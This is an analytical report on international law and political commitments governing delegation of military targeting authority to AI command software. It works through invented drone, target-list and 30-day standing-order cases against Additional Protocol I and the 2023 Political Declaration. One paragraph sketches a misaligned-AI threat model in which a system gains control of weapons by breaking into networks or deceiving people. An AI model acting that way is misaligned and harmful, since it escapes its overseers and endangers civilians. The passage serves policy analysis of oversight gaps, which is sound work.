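# International norms on military AI and whether they limit delegated authority

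## What does it mean to delegate military authority to an AI system?

International norms on military AI are the treaties, customary rules, resolutions, declarations and expert texts in which states set out how armed forces may use artificial intelligence. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, lists autonomous weapons, decision-support systems, cyber operations, logistics, surveillance and intelligence analysis among these uses. Diplomats have focused mostly on autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets by themselves, but armed forces are also developing software that directs many weapons and units at once. Do the norms limit how much authority a commander may hand to such software, or only the autonomy of the weapon?

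Military authority is the right to give orders and commit forces. Commanders routinely delegate it but keep the responsibility, which, according to Small Wars Journal's *Commandership*, comes with the post and does not pass down the chain of command. Many Western armed forces profess a form of delegation called mission command. The commander states an intent (the purpose, method and end state of an operation), sets how much risk is acceptable, and leaves subordinates to decide how to act (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, *Meaningful Human Command*, 2026). Hepworth and colleagues want to extend this model to AI-enabled systems because close human control over each action would waste much of what more autonomous robots can do. They concede that several principles of mission command fit machines only in some contexts.

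A lieutenant has legal duties of their own, so a commander who delegates to one adds a second responsible person to the chain. Delegating to software does not, because a program has no legal duties. As the ICRC told the United Nations, the humans who use a system must comply with the law, and the system cannot do it for them.

### Autonomy in the weapon, authority in the software

Onboard autonomy is a weapon's ability to find and attack targets by itself after someone has launched or activated it. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), sensors measure heat, shape, movement or a radar signal, and the weapon compares the readings with a "target profile", a general description of, say, a type of military vehicle. A match triggers the attack, so the person who activated the weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where.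 This does not require AI. Mines work this way, and so do some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until a target appears.

A decision-support system analyses data and proposes targets or actions, which a human then approves or rejects. Blanchard and Bruun, researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, compared these systems with autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (2025). They divide targeting into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets, carrying out the mission and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons operate only while a mission is under way. Decision support can in principle serve all four phases, though its use in setting goals is still largely an aspiration. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it attacks unless something stops it, whereas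 a false entry on a target list harms nobody unless a person accepts it and acts on it.

Standing authority is permission for a system to take a class of military decisions over a period without new human approval for each one. The most obvious candidate for such authority is command software, which assigns targets, tasks or forces across many weapons and units. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) describes a hypothetical but plausible version built on a large language model. A commander enters the order "maintain air superiority over sector 7", and the software splits it into sub-goals, such as surveilling the sector, identifying threats and coordinating interceptors. When a new radar track appears, the software immediately reorders those sub-goals without anyone rewriting the task list. Davidovic notes that there is no public evidence that Lattice, a command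 product from the US company Anduril, has a language model at its core.

Standing authority can put far more force under one system than onboard autonomy can. Fuel, sensor range and the number of warheads limit what a single autonomous drone can do, while command software is limited only by the authority the order grants and the weapons on the network.

The weapons on that network may need little autonomy of their own. If the software picks a target and sends a drone to it, the drone only has to fly there and hit it. Under the ICRC's definition, a weapon is not autonomous merely because it navigates by itself or locks on to a target that someone or something else has defined. So a rule applied to each drone separately could fail to cover any of them, even though software on a server was choosing the targets.

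These categories blur in practice. Blanchard and Bruun point to the US Patriot air-defence missile, which has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages the selected target independently. Both modes use the same launcher and differ only in the configuration, the rules of engagement and the orders in force. It is therefore safer to classify systems by what a person still has to approve than by the type of equipment.

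### Three cases

Three invented cases fix these differences in numbers.

In the drone case, an officer launches one drone to search a square five kilometres on a side for one hour. The drone attacks whatever matches its target profile.

In the target-list case, software analyses intelligence and proposes targets. An officer approves or rejects each one before any attack, an arrangement known as per-strike approval.

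In the standing-order case, a commander signs an order that lets command software assign any target in five classes, such as artillery or air-defence radars, to any of 200 drones. The order covers an area of 40 by 60 kilometres for 30 days and does not require approval for each strike.

| | Drone case | Target-list case | Standing-order case |
|---|---|---|---|
| What picks the target | The drone's sensors and target profile | Software proposes, an officer decides | Command software |
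| Human decision | One per launch | One per attack | One for 30 days |
| Weapons | 1 | Any the officer chooses | 200 |
| Area | 25 square km | No fixed area | 2,400 square km |
| Time | 1 hour | No fixed period | 720 hours |

The standing order covers 96 times the area of the drone case, lasts 720 times as long and involves 200 times as many weapons. If each drone destroys itself when it attacks, one signed order permits up to 200 attacks. If the drones return and each makes one attack a day, it permits 6,000 over the month. The ICRC holds that anyone who uses an autonomous weapon must make sure in advance that every possible strike would be lawful throughout the area and period of operation, allowing for foreseeable changes on the ground. An officer with recent imagery might manage this for 25 square kilometres and an hour. It is harder for 2,400 square kilometres and a month, because front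 lines move and civilians leave villages and return.

Agent Network, a US programme, is a real counterpart to the target-list case. Its AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the programme "does not autonomously select or strike targets".

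The value of that assurance depends on what the approval involves. If software proposes 100 targets in a ten-hour shift, the officer has six minutes for each. Davidovic thinks haste is not the only problem, and compares the officer to a prosecutor who charges an innocent person because the police left out evidence of an alibi. Where AI agents choose and merge the data, Davidovic concludes, a final human sign-off is little more than window-dressing. The comparison does show that approval can be a poor safeguard against bad information, but an officer who must approve each attack can still refuse one or all of them, and can stop when something looks wrong. In the standing-order case, the officer does not approve each attack.

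Parts of the standing-order case are already in development. In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for adopting commercial technology, offered up to $100 million for an "orchestrator", software that turns a commander's spoken or written intent into tasks for a fleet of uncrewed vehicles. Its *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) quotes a general who wants humans to give orders in plain language and says they must always understand what the system is doing and why. By 19 November the programme had advanced, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), and aimed to let a single operator direct a mixed fleet. Neither announcement makes clear whether that operator would have to approve each attack.

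Chinese state television made a claim of similar scale in January 2026. It showed a test by the National University of Defense Technology in which one soldier could control more than 200 drones while algorithms allocated the tasks (Asia Society, 2026). The state-owned electronics group CETC says that one person can control a swarm of 96, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) quotes CETC engineers as saying that the drones can finish a mission together without any signal. These claims come from developers and broadcasters, and they concern the number of drones rather than a month of authority to attack, but they make 200 drones a realistic figure.

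One argument for delegating on this scale is that requiring a person to approve every strike slows a large fleet down and lets an enemy stop it altogether by jamming the radio link. *Synthesized Command & Control*, an article from the US National Defense University, proposes building the commander's intent and operational limits into the system so that they apply continuously, in place of occasional human intervention. On that view, a well-drafted standing order is itself a form of control. The argument has some force, but only if the limits are tight and the software applies them as the commander intended.

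An AI system can also hold wide authority without taking part in any attack. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public opinion in nine countries, distinguishes how directly a system takes part in lethal force from how much decision-making authority humans give it. The US Army's interest in driverless transport, for which the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and the Army Launch Driverless Cars Prize Challenge* (2026) announced $30 million in prizes, is an example from logistics. Software could also hold standing authority to decide where surveillance aircraft fly or which brigade moves towards a border. A norm that applies only to attacks covers none of these examples, even though a troop movement can alarm a neighbouring state and a commander without fuel cannot fight.

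Standing authority also matters to people who worry about misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its operators did not intend. In many of their scenarios, the system must first gain control of weapons by breaking into networks or deceiving people. Command software with a standing order would already have that control, because for 30 days its instructions would reach the drones through the proper channel without anyone expecting to approve them. The Modern War Institute at West Point has described a gap between the authority a commander holds and the authority a fielded system exercises in the seconds before anyone can intervene. Under a standing order, the commander agrees to extend that interval from seconds to a month.

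### Kinds of instrument

States have several ways to make a norm, and these differ in legal force.

A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that consent to it. The main forum for autonomous weapons is the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

Customary law forms when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. It binds even states that never signed a treaty containing the same rule, although a state that persistently objected while the rule was forming may be exempt. Customary rules on new military software are hard to establish because governments keep most of their practice secret.

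A General Assembly resolution records the view of the UN's members, each of which has one vote. Resolutions on military matters are non-binding recommendations, but they can start talks, request reports and show how many governments support an idea.

In a political declaration, such as the 2023 Political Declaration on military AI, which the United States sponsored, governments make commitments to one another without creating legal duties. A state that breaks such a commitment may do some damage to its reputation, but no court can enforce the commitment.

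An expert report sets out what a group of specialists could agree on. Participants in the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts mostly speak for their states, so a consensus report carries political weight, but it is not law. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists the outcomes that states have proposed there over the years: a binding instrument, a political declaration, a technical compilation of existing law and good practice, or no new legal measure. The group's mandate for 2024 and 2025 was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so the text it adopted in September 2026 does not settle what legal form it might later take.

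A national directive, such as the US directive on autonomy in weapons, is an order from a government to its own forces. Officers who ignore it risk punishment, but the government can rewrite it, and other states have no right to demand that the government follow it.

### Four tests

Four tests help show whether a norm constrains the three cases: whether it covers the case, whether it sets a limit, whether it legally binds anyone, and whether states observe it and others can verify that they do.

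The ICRC's position paper on autonomous weapons, a proposal that states have not adopted as a norm, shows how the tests can give different results. The paper covers the drone case but not the target-list case, because the ICRC expressly set decision-support systems aside. Whether it covers the standing-order case depends on whether 200 drones and the software that directs them count as one weapon system. The UN's description of a lethal autonomous weapon raises the same difficulty.

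The paper does well on content. The ICRC asks for limits on types of target and on the duration, scale and geographic area of an operation, and for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. An officer could check a planned mission against these limits and find that it breaks them. A statement that only repeats states' duty to obey existing law adds no limits of this kind, however many governments endorse it.

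The paper is not legally binding, but militaries sometimes observe limits without being legally bound to. According to the ICRC's survey of current practice, they use most autonomous weapons only where civilians are absent, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time and can intervene. Armed forces adopted these practices without a treaty on autonomous weapons, probably in part out of caution and a wish to keep their own troops safe. They can abandon such practices more easily than treaty obligations, and the ICRC sees the constraints loosening.

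Limits on delegated authority are harder to verify than older kinds of arms control, in which inspectors could count missiles or watch a factory. A drone that waits for an officer's approval can look exactly like one that takes its targets from software under a standing order. The evidence that distinguishes them is in the written order, the software settings and the approval records, which armed forces rarely show to outsiders.

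## What do the existing laws of war require when a machine takes part in an attack?

International humanitarian law (IHL), the formal name for the laws of war, has no special rule for software that picks targets, but it still applies because it covers every means and method of warfare, as the ICRC notes in its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI. States have repeatedly confirmed this for autonomous weapons, most recently in the September 2026 text. The main written rules on attacks are in the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (Additional Protocol I), which states adopted in 1977.

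Under the principle of distinction, attackers may aim only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. They must spare soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage at that time. A tank qualifies by its nature, and a hotel qualifies by its use for as long as it houses troops.

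Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The law gives no formula for the comparison.

Attackers must also take precautions. They have to do everything feasible to check the target, choose weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm, warn civilians where circumstances allow, and cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. "Feasible" means practically possible, taking both humanitarian and military needs into account.

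### Which states the rules bind

By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the Protocol, according to Wikiwand's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. China, Russia, Britain and France are all parties. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey never signed.

Customary law also binds these six states. According to the ICRC's online casebook, the rules on hostilities are found in both the Protocol and customary law, for wars between states and civil wars alike. In its entry on precautions, the ICRC pairs the duties in Article 57 with rules 15 to 21 of its study of customary law. The US government criticised that study's methods in 2006 and does not accept every rule in it, but the Pentagon's manual comes close to the Protocol on checking targets. As the international lawyer Aurel Sari notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*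 (2026), the manual lists a review of the accuracy and reliability of the intelligence among the feasible precautions. Customary law is less settled on the legal review of new weapons, which the United States conducts under its own regulations.

### The provisions that bear on delegation

Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The ICRC says reviewers must be able to predict how an autonomous weapon will behave in normal use, and must review it again if machine learning changes how it selects targets. The Protocol does not require states to publish these reviews, and governments volunteer little about how they apply the treaty. Only 19 sent information for the United Nations' *Status of the Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions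 of 1949* (2024).

Sari distinguishes weapons from decision-support software, such as Anduril's Lattice, because a human makes a decision between the software's output and any use of force. Under a standing order there is no such decision, so there is a good case for treating command software as part of the weapon system and reviewing it.

The harder problem is that a commander can widen a machine's authority just by changing an order. For example, Rafael, the Israeli company that makes the SPICE-250 guided bomb, says the user's policy and rules of engagement determine whether the bomb may attack something else when it cannot find its assigned target. Similarly, a state could review a drone that waits for an officer's approval, then drop the approval step a year later without altering any component. The new order might count as a new method of warfare and so require a fresh review, but the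 Protocol does not define that term.

Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence", but it leaves open when an attack by an autonomous system begins. In the ICRC's view, each time the system selects and strikes a target is a separate attack, which begins when a human activates the system. In the standing-order case, up to 6,000 attacks could therefore begin when someone switches the software on, some of them a month before the resulting strike. Other lawyers hold that an attack begins only when the weapon releases force against a selected target. The starting point matters because planners have to make their legal judgements before the attack.

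Article 57 places the main duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". At the conference that drafted the Protocol, Switzerland and Austria thought that only senior commanders could realistically carry them out. Sari finds that most states now reject that limit. The British manual extends the duties to a single soldier who opens fire on their own initiative. Its test is whether the person has any discretion over how the attack goes ahead. In the standing-order case nobody has that discretion over an individual strike, so the people who plan or decide upon the attack are the commander who signs the order and the staff who draft it.

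Under Articles 86 and 87, on command responsibility, states must require commanders to prevent breaches by their subordinates and to suppress and report any that occur. Superiors are liable if they knew, or had information from which they should have concluded, that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach, and they failed to take all feasible measures to stop it.

Both articles assume a human subordinate. A commander who lets a lieutenant shell a village is responsible for failing to restrain the lieutenant, but software cannot commit a breach in that sense. The commander is still responsible for deciding on the attack, and for any staff who see the software hitting civilians and let it continue. But criminal liability usually depends on what somebody knew or intended. If the software misidentifies a bus as a rocket launcher and nobody had reason to expect it, the state may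 owe compensation, but a court would struggle to convict anyone.

### How close to the strike must the human decision be?

Some lawyers read Article 57 as requiring a human judgement very near the attack. Sari cites Richard Moyes, who argued in 2016 that a machine may not attack an objective unless a human has applied legal judgement to that specific objective at that time. Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti go further and consider autonomous weapons unlawful because a machine cannot exercise the discretion the law demands of an attacker.

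The ICRC also holds that humans must judge whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate this to a machine. It therefore demands that users judge every possible strike in advance, since no human takes part in choosing targets after the system is activated. So the ICRC does not demand that a human approve each strike, although it wants users to be able to supervise the system and switch it off wherever feasible.

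Other lawyers are less strict about how far planners may be from an attack. Marco Sassòli accepts distance in both time and place, provided that planners set the parameters and make sure the machine has the information to apply them. Landmines are a precedent, since a soldier who lays an anti-vehicle mine may make the last human decision months before it explodes. But states found the general rules insufficient for mines and added requirements such as fencing, monitoring and limits on how long a mine stays active. Most states later banned anti-personnel mines.

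Sari objects that nobody can fulfil the duty to verify a target when the system is activated, because there is no target yet. A commander may know that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets as a class without knowing whether the object a sensor later detects is a launcher or a lorry.

Sari divides verification into four steps: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the object is legally a military objective, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that passed those checks. With the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, humans make the legal decision before launch and the machine does much of the rest. People decide that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, load a library of the radars' signals and set how close a match must be. The Harpy then circles over an area, compares any signal it picks up with the library and dives on a match.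 It aborts if the radar stops transmitting.

Sari reasons that if the law forbade machines to verify targets, every autonomous weapon would be unlawful, which is not the position of the ICRC or most states. Article 57 also does not expressly reserve verification for humans. It does require them to do everything feasible to verify targets, so a person must check the target where that is practical and would be more reliable, other things being equal. In Sari's view, this requirement can cease to apply when the military disadvantage of human checking would far outweigh the added protection, provided that the machine can verify targets well enough.

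States disagree on how certain an attacker must be that a target is lawful, and the Protocol gives no numerical confidence threshold for a programmer to use. Britain gives a target the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is substantial, Norway permits an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, and France and Spain ask for reasonable certainty.

Sari's reading fits the wording of Article 57 better than a ban on all machine verification does. Its weakness is that an armed force could build a fleet that operates too fast for anyone to supervise, then argue that supervision was not feasible. But the ICRC holds that using an autonomous weapon cannot excuse omitting a precaution that would have been feasible with a different weapon. A commander who could use a slower, supervised system may therefore have to use it.

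Governments have not settled the dispute. Early in 2026 the chair of the expert group described human judgement and control as necessary for autonomous weapons to comply with IHL, not as an obligation IHL already contains. This counts against the claim that existing law requires a human decision near every strike. Such disagreement is one reason the ICRC wants a new treaty.

### Can a commander judge proportionality weeks ahead?

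A proportionality judgement compares civilian harm with military advantage, and both can change within a month. Suppose a commander signs an order that allows software to attack a class of targets, including air-defence radars, for 30 days. On the day of signing, one of these radars stands beside an empty barn. Three weeks later, 40 displaced people are sleeping in the barn and the air offensive that made the radar important is over, but the order still covers the radar. A fixed limit, such as a ban on strikes likely to kill more than two civilians, would not solve the problem, because two deaths might be proportionate on the first day and excessive three weeks later.

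The commander's order to hit five classes of target wherever they appear for 30 days is hard to treat as one attack. Ten parties to the Protocol, including Britain, France and Germany, hold that military advantage should be assessed from the attack as a whole, and the same position appears in the US manual. The ICRC accepts this for linked strikes, such as those on several radars in one air-defence system, but holds that such an attack must be a finite event with defined limits. Even if the month of strikes were one attack, that would change only how military advantage is assessed, because the number of civilians near each target would still depend on the day.

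For Sari, the proportionality rule does not come into play until the machine has chosen a target. There are then three ways to comply:

- The machine sends its sensor data to a person, who makes the judgement. This slows the operation down.
- The machine makes the judgement itself, which Sari considers beyond current AI.
- The machine breaks off whenever it detects a risk to civilians, so that there is nothing to weigh.

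Breaking off the attack seems the most realistic option when an authorisation lasts a long time, though it would mean many missed targets. It would also be difficult to avoid every risk to civilian property, such as a farm building next to a gun.

The duty to take precautions continues after the commander approves the attack. According to the ICRC, instructions issued in advance are not enough on their own, because attackers must do everything feasible to stop an attack that becomes unlawful. A speaker at the Sanremo Roundtable said this duty falls on whoever has the authority and the practical ability to act (International Institute of Humanitarian Law, 2021).

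Armed forces already recognise that target lists drawn up by people can go out of date. The British manual instructs staff to keep reviewing them, because an enemy headquarters may stop being a military objective once the unit moves away. Under the Danish and Norwegian manuals, putting a target on an approved list does not complete the duty to verify it.

A judgement made on day 1 can therefore support a strike on day 28 only if the order's limits keep the relevant facts stable. The commander could confine the drones to a zone that civilians have left, allow only targets that are military by nature, such as artillery, and make the drones break off an attack if people appear. Staff would have to check the zone regularly and stop the software when something changed. The law sets no maximum number of days, but if staff check the zone every day, the commander could sign a new order each morning,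 so the 30-day term would save little work.

### What this law does not reach

Most of these rules apply only to attacks. Supply, surveillance flights and troop movements are not acts of violence, so software could direct them without triggering the rules on proportionality or target verification. Article 57 also requires constant care to spare civilians in military operations generally. CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions*, a legal guide from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, distinguishes this general duty from the additional duties for attacks. A commander whose software routes tanks through a crowded town could breach the general duty, but that duty does not limit how many decisions the software may make.

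The Protocol also largely excludes peacetime delegation. Under Article 3, it applies once an armed conflict begins, except for provisions that always apply, such as the duty to review new weapons. A government could therefore give software standing authority to return fire along a border without triggering the rules on attacks. If the software later started a war, IHL would govern its strikes and the UN Charter would govern the resort to force, but neither sets conditions for the original delegation. Human rights law governs policing and permits force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. The ICRC (2026) considers autonomous weapons that target people probably incompatible with human rights law.

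IHL also leaves states free to organise their own chains of command. Article 43 requires armed forces to be under a command that is responsible to the state for its subordinates' conduct. This implies that people are in charge at some level, but it does not reserve any particular decision for a human or for an officer of a given rank. A general could put software in charge of assigning targets along a whole front. That might be unwise, but it would break no rule if people met their own duties and every strike was lawful.

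### The law applied to the three cases

The law covers the drone case fairly well. The drone is a weapon, so Article 36 requires a review, and the officer who launches it decides on the attack. If the target profile is limited to military vehicles, the officer can plausibly foresee what the drone might hit because the flight is so short. Launching it over a town, where civilian lorries could match the profile, would probably be an indiscriminate attack.

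In the target-list case, the officer who approves each strike has all the duties in Article 57, including assessing how reliable the software's information is. Six minutes may be enough to check a tank in an open field but far too little for a house where a fighter might be staying. If the target is not urgent and further checks are practical, an officer who approves the strike without them has not done everything feasible.

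The standing-order case is lawful only under demanding conditions. On the ICRC's reading, the commander must judge a whole month of possible strikes in advance, which is hardly conceivable unless the area is free of civilians. The ICRC would probably also regard the 200 drones as inherently indiscriminate if they coordinated through machine learning in ways the commander could not predict. On Sari's reading, the order could be lawful if the software reliably verified each target and either broke off the attack or referred the decision to a person when civilians were at risk. Neither reading generally requires a person to approve each strike. On both readings, a commander breaks the law by signing the order for a populated district and then no longer checking on the strikes when staff could have kept watch, even if the order lasts three days instead of 30.

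## What does the 2023 Political Declaration commit states to?

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* has no legal force, but it covers more military activities than the laws of war, which mostly govern attacks. It also applies to intelligence, logistics and personnel management. The US State Department published the first version, which contained twelve "best practices", on 16 February 2023 at a summit on military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea organised in The Hague. In November 2023 a second version replaced these with ten measures, lettered A to J. Other governments have endorsed this second version.

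Much of the declaration's content was already American policy. According to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), the February version put into international form AI principles that the Pentagon and NATO had adopted earlier. By late October no other state had publicly endorsed it. Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, saw this as the draft's main failing, because the United States was "largely speaking alone". US diplomats then negotiated new wording with other governments.

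### How the text changed in 2023

Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* lists the practices in the February version of the declaration. Several clauses relevant to delegation are worded differently in the November version.

| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Human control and involvement in all critical actions | No mention |
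| Human judgement | "Appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment" | "Appropriate care" |
| Senior oversight | Covers "all" AI capabilities with high-consequence applications | "All" removed, "effectively and appropriately" added |
| Shutting systems down | States design in the ability to disengage or deactivate | States adopt "appropriate safeguards", with deactivation as an example |
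| Training | Users understand what a system can and cannot do | The same, plus a warning about automation bias |
| Design records | Auditable | Auditable by and transparent to the state's own defence personnel |
| Exports | States discuss how to apply the practices to exports | No mention |

The most significant cut from the February text was a sentence on nuclear weapons. It said states should "maintain human control and involvement" in every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision to use them. Britain, France and the United States had made the same commitment in a 2022 working paper, according to the Stockholm institute SIPRI (2025). Palayer and Bruun (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, explain that some governments thought the sentence legitimised nuclear weapons and were reluctant to sign a text that contained it. The United States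 dropped it to gain their support. The commitment reappeared elsewhere, for example at a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2024.

The nuclear sentence was also the only clause in either version that called for human involvement in every military decision of a particular kind. The November text has no such clause for any use of force, nuclear or conventional.

Depp considers the other changes either improvements or very minor. The warning about automation bias and the stronger wording on design records are improvements, but the deletion of "appropriate levels of human judgment" is hard to call minor in a text about delegation. The phrase echoed the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. It specified no level, so a state that wanted to delegate widely could have accepted it, but it gave other governments grounds to ask what level an endorser thought appropriate for a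 month-long order, and why. Neither Depp nor the Pentagon official who co-wrote a commentary on the final text explains the deletion.

### Why the definitions cover command software

The February version defined artificial intelligence as the ability of machines to perform tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence. DefenseScoop quotes its examples, which ranged from recognising patterns to "taking action". The November version keeps this definition but replaces "taking action" with "generating recommendations". It adds that an AI application might guide an autonomous physical system or perform purely digital tasks. Software that assigns targets to drones fits both definitions.

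*The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) goes through the declaration clause by clause and resolves most of the remaining doubt about its meaning. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons, helped develop the declaration, but Chris Jenks, a legal adviser to the US Army, did not. They stress that "military AI capabilities" covers more than autonomous weapons, including decision-support systems, the merging of intelligence data, payroll, and software that helps choose whom to promote.

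The declaration therefore covers the drone, target-list and standing-order cases. Applying it does not require deciding whether 200 drones and the server that directs them are one weapon system, the question that makes the ICRC's position hard to apply.

The November text describes autonomy as a "spectrum" and says it involves a system operating without further human intervention after activation. Both a drone on a one-hour flight and command software running for a month fit that description, but the declaration does not specify how much autonomy is too much.

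### What each measure would require

The Declaration lists ten measures that states "should" take. In the closing commitments, endorsing states use a firmer verb and promise that they "will" implement the measures. How much this requires depends on the wording of each measure, and six of the ten contain the word "appropriate" or "appropriately".

The wording that sounds most like a rule on delegation is in the preamble, which says that military use of AI needs to be accountable, including through use "within a responsible human chain of command and control". The U.S. Department of State (2023) had used the same words in the February preamble. Steene and Jenks do not discuss the phrase. To comply, a state would have to know which people answer for what a system does. Most armed forces can already name them, and Additional Protocol I already requires a responsible command. A stricter reading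 would bar software from sitting between two people in the chain, for instance by giving orders to a pilot. Even that reading would allow command software that gives tasks only to drones, since no human takes orders from it.

Under measure C, senior officials oversee the development and deployment of AI with "high-consequence applications". A government without such a procedure would have to decide which systems qualify and have a senior official review them. Steene and Jenks cite US Directive 3000.09, which requires senior approval for most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. They also note that measure C does not cover use. Once officials have approved command software for service, measure C does not require them to oversee the orders under which it runs, so a commander could lengthen a standing order from three days to 30 without asking them.

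Under Measure G, a state would have to teach both the commanders who approve the use of AI and the people who operate it what the software can and cannot do. It would also have to warn them about automation bias, the habit of agreeing with a machine without thinking. This training is useful in the target-list case, although a well-trained officer still has only six minutes for each target. In the standing-order case, the commander makes one informed judgement about using the system, and Measure G does not call for another when the software picks a target.

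Measure H comes closest to limiting delegated authority. Under it, states should ensure that AI systems have "explicit, well-defined uses" and are engineered for them. A government would have to write down what its command software was for before building it, and an open-ended mission such as "maintain air superiority over sector 7" would fit this requirement badly. Steene and Jenks argue that the vaguer a system's intended use, the more likely it is to do something nobody wanted. Mallory Stewart, then an assistant secretary of state, made a similar point in an interview with Breaking Defense (*US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push*, 2024), using the example of lawyers fined for filing ChatGPT-written briefs that cited invented cases.

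However, a use can be explicit and well defined but still very broad, such as "Assign any target in these five classes to any of these 200 drones, inside this rectangle, for 30 days."

Measure I calls for rigorous testing within a system's defined uses and throughout its life. Steene and Jenks add that the worse a failure would be, the more rigorous the testing should be. For the standing order, engineers would have to test the software with the whole fleet, not just one drone, and for long enough to catch faults that appear only once a week. If the software keeps learning in service, the state should check that its safety features still work.

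Together, measures H and I set a kind of limit, because a commander should not use software for a task unless someone has defined that task and tested the software on it. Software tested only against artillery and radars, for example, would need more tests before a commander added supply lorries to its targets. But each state decides for itself what counts as passing these tests.

Under Measure J, a state would need some way to notice unintended behaviour and respond to it, for example by deactivating the system. The safeguard can be automatic. Steene and Jenks give the example of self-destruct systems on space rockets, which react faster than human monitors can. In the standing-order case, jamming might prevent staff from switching the drones off, so a careful state would program them to return or shut down after losing contact, though the measure leaves that choice to the state.

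Measure J covers more than malfunctions. The safeguards should also help to avoid unintended consequences, which Steene and Jenks note can follow from lawful conduct. In the earlier radar example, 40 displaced people have come to sleep in the barn beside the radar since the commander signed the order. A state that took measure J seriously would want its software to detect them and withhold the attack.

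### The standing-order case

Suppose officials in an endorsing state approve the command software for service, lawyers review it, engineers test it with 200 drones, the commander completes a course, and staff can shut the fleet down. The commander may then sign the 30-day order. No measure in the Declaration limits the number of days, drones, attacks or square kilometres, or requires a person to approve each strike. The same state could authorise 2,000 drones for 300 days once it had tested the software at that scale.

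The declaration would still affect a state in a hurry. Testing, training and senior review take time, and a government that did them properly might find that its software was not good enough. It would then have stopped the order because of its own test results, since the declaration does not prohibit delegating that much authority.

A state that skipped the tests would break a political promise, but other governments would probably not find out. Endorsing states promise to release "appropriate information" about how they implement the measures, but the text sets no format or deadline and creates no body to read what they release. Measure F allows only a state's own defence personnel to audit design methods and data, and Steene and Jenks confirm that it gives outsiders no access. The measure covers how a system was developed, but not the signed order or the approval records.

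### Who has endorsed it

States endorsed the rewritten declaration quickly. CNAS's *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails* counted 31 signatories when Vice President Harris announced it in London on 1 November 2023, though Steene and Jenks give 32. The total was 45 by 13 November, according to Amber Wang of the South China Morning Post, and 47 later that month, according to the Pentagon's news service (Vergun 2023, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*). There were 54 by March 2024, and Palayer and Bruun give 58 for the end of December 2024. The State Department does not appear to have published a later total.

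The endorsers include Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Australia, as well as states with much smaller armed forces, such as Libya and the Dominican Republic. China and Russia did not join. India, Pakistan and Israel had not joined by March 2024, which left Britain, France and the United States as the only nuclear-armed endorsers. The Blaze also listed Brazil and Saudi Arabia as non-endorsers that month. Depp noted the absence of Norway, a NATO member, and the Philippines, where the United States hoped to base autonomous systems.

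Russia, Israel and China have not endorsed the Declaration, even though it is only a political commitment. Their absence matters more for the standing-order case than the total number of endorsers suggests, because Russia and Israel have been fighting wars in which AI plays a part, and Chinese developers advertise drone swarms of about the size in the example.

### Whether the process is still running

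Endorsing states met for the first time on 19 and 20 March 2024. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use* (2024) records 161 participants from 60 countries. Breaking Defense reported that 46 of those countries had endorsed the declaration and 14 came as observers. They set up three working groups:

- The United States and Bahrain led the group on assurance, which dealt with defined uses, testing and safeguards.
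- Canada and Portugal led the group on accountability, which dealt with training, documentation and appropriate care.
- Austria led the group on oversight, which dealt with legal reviews, senior officials and unintended bias.

The participants planned to reconvene in 2025, but the last official activity on the public record is an October 2024 event at the United Nations. Supporters held it to promote the declaration and describe the cooperation under way, and UN Web TV recorded it as *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*.

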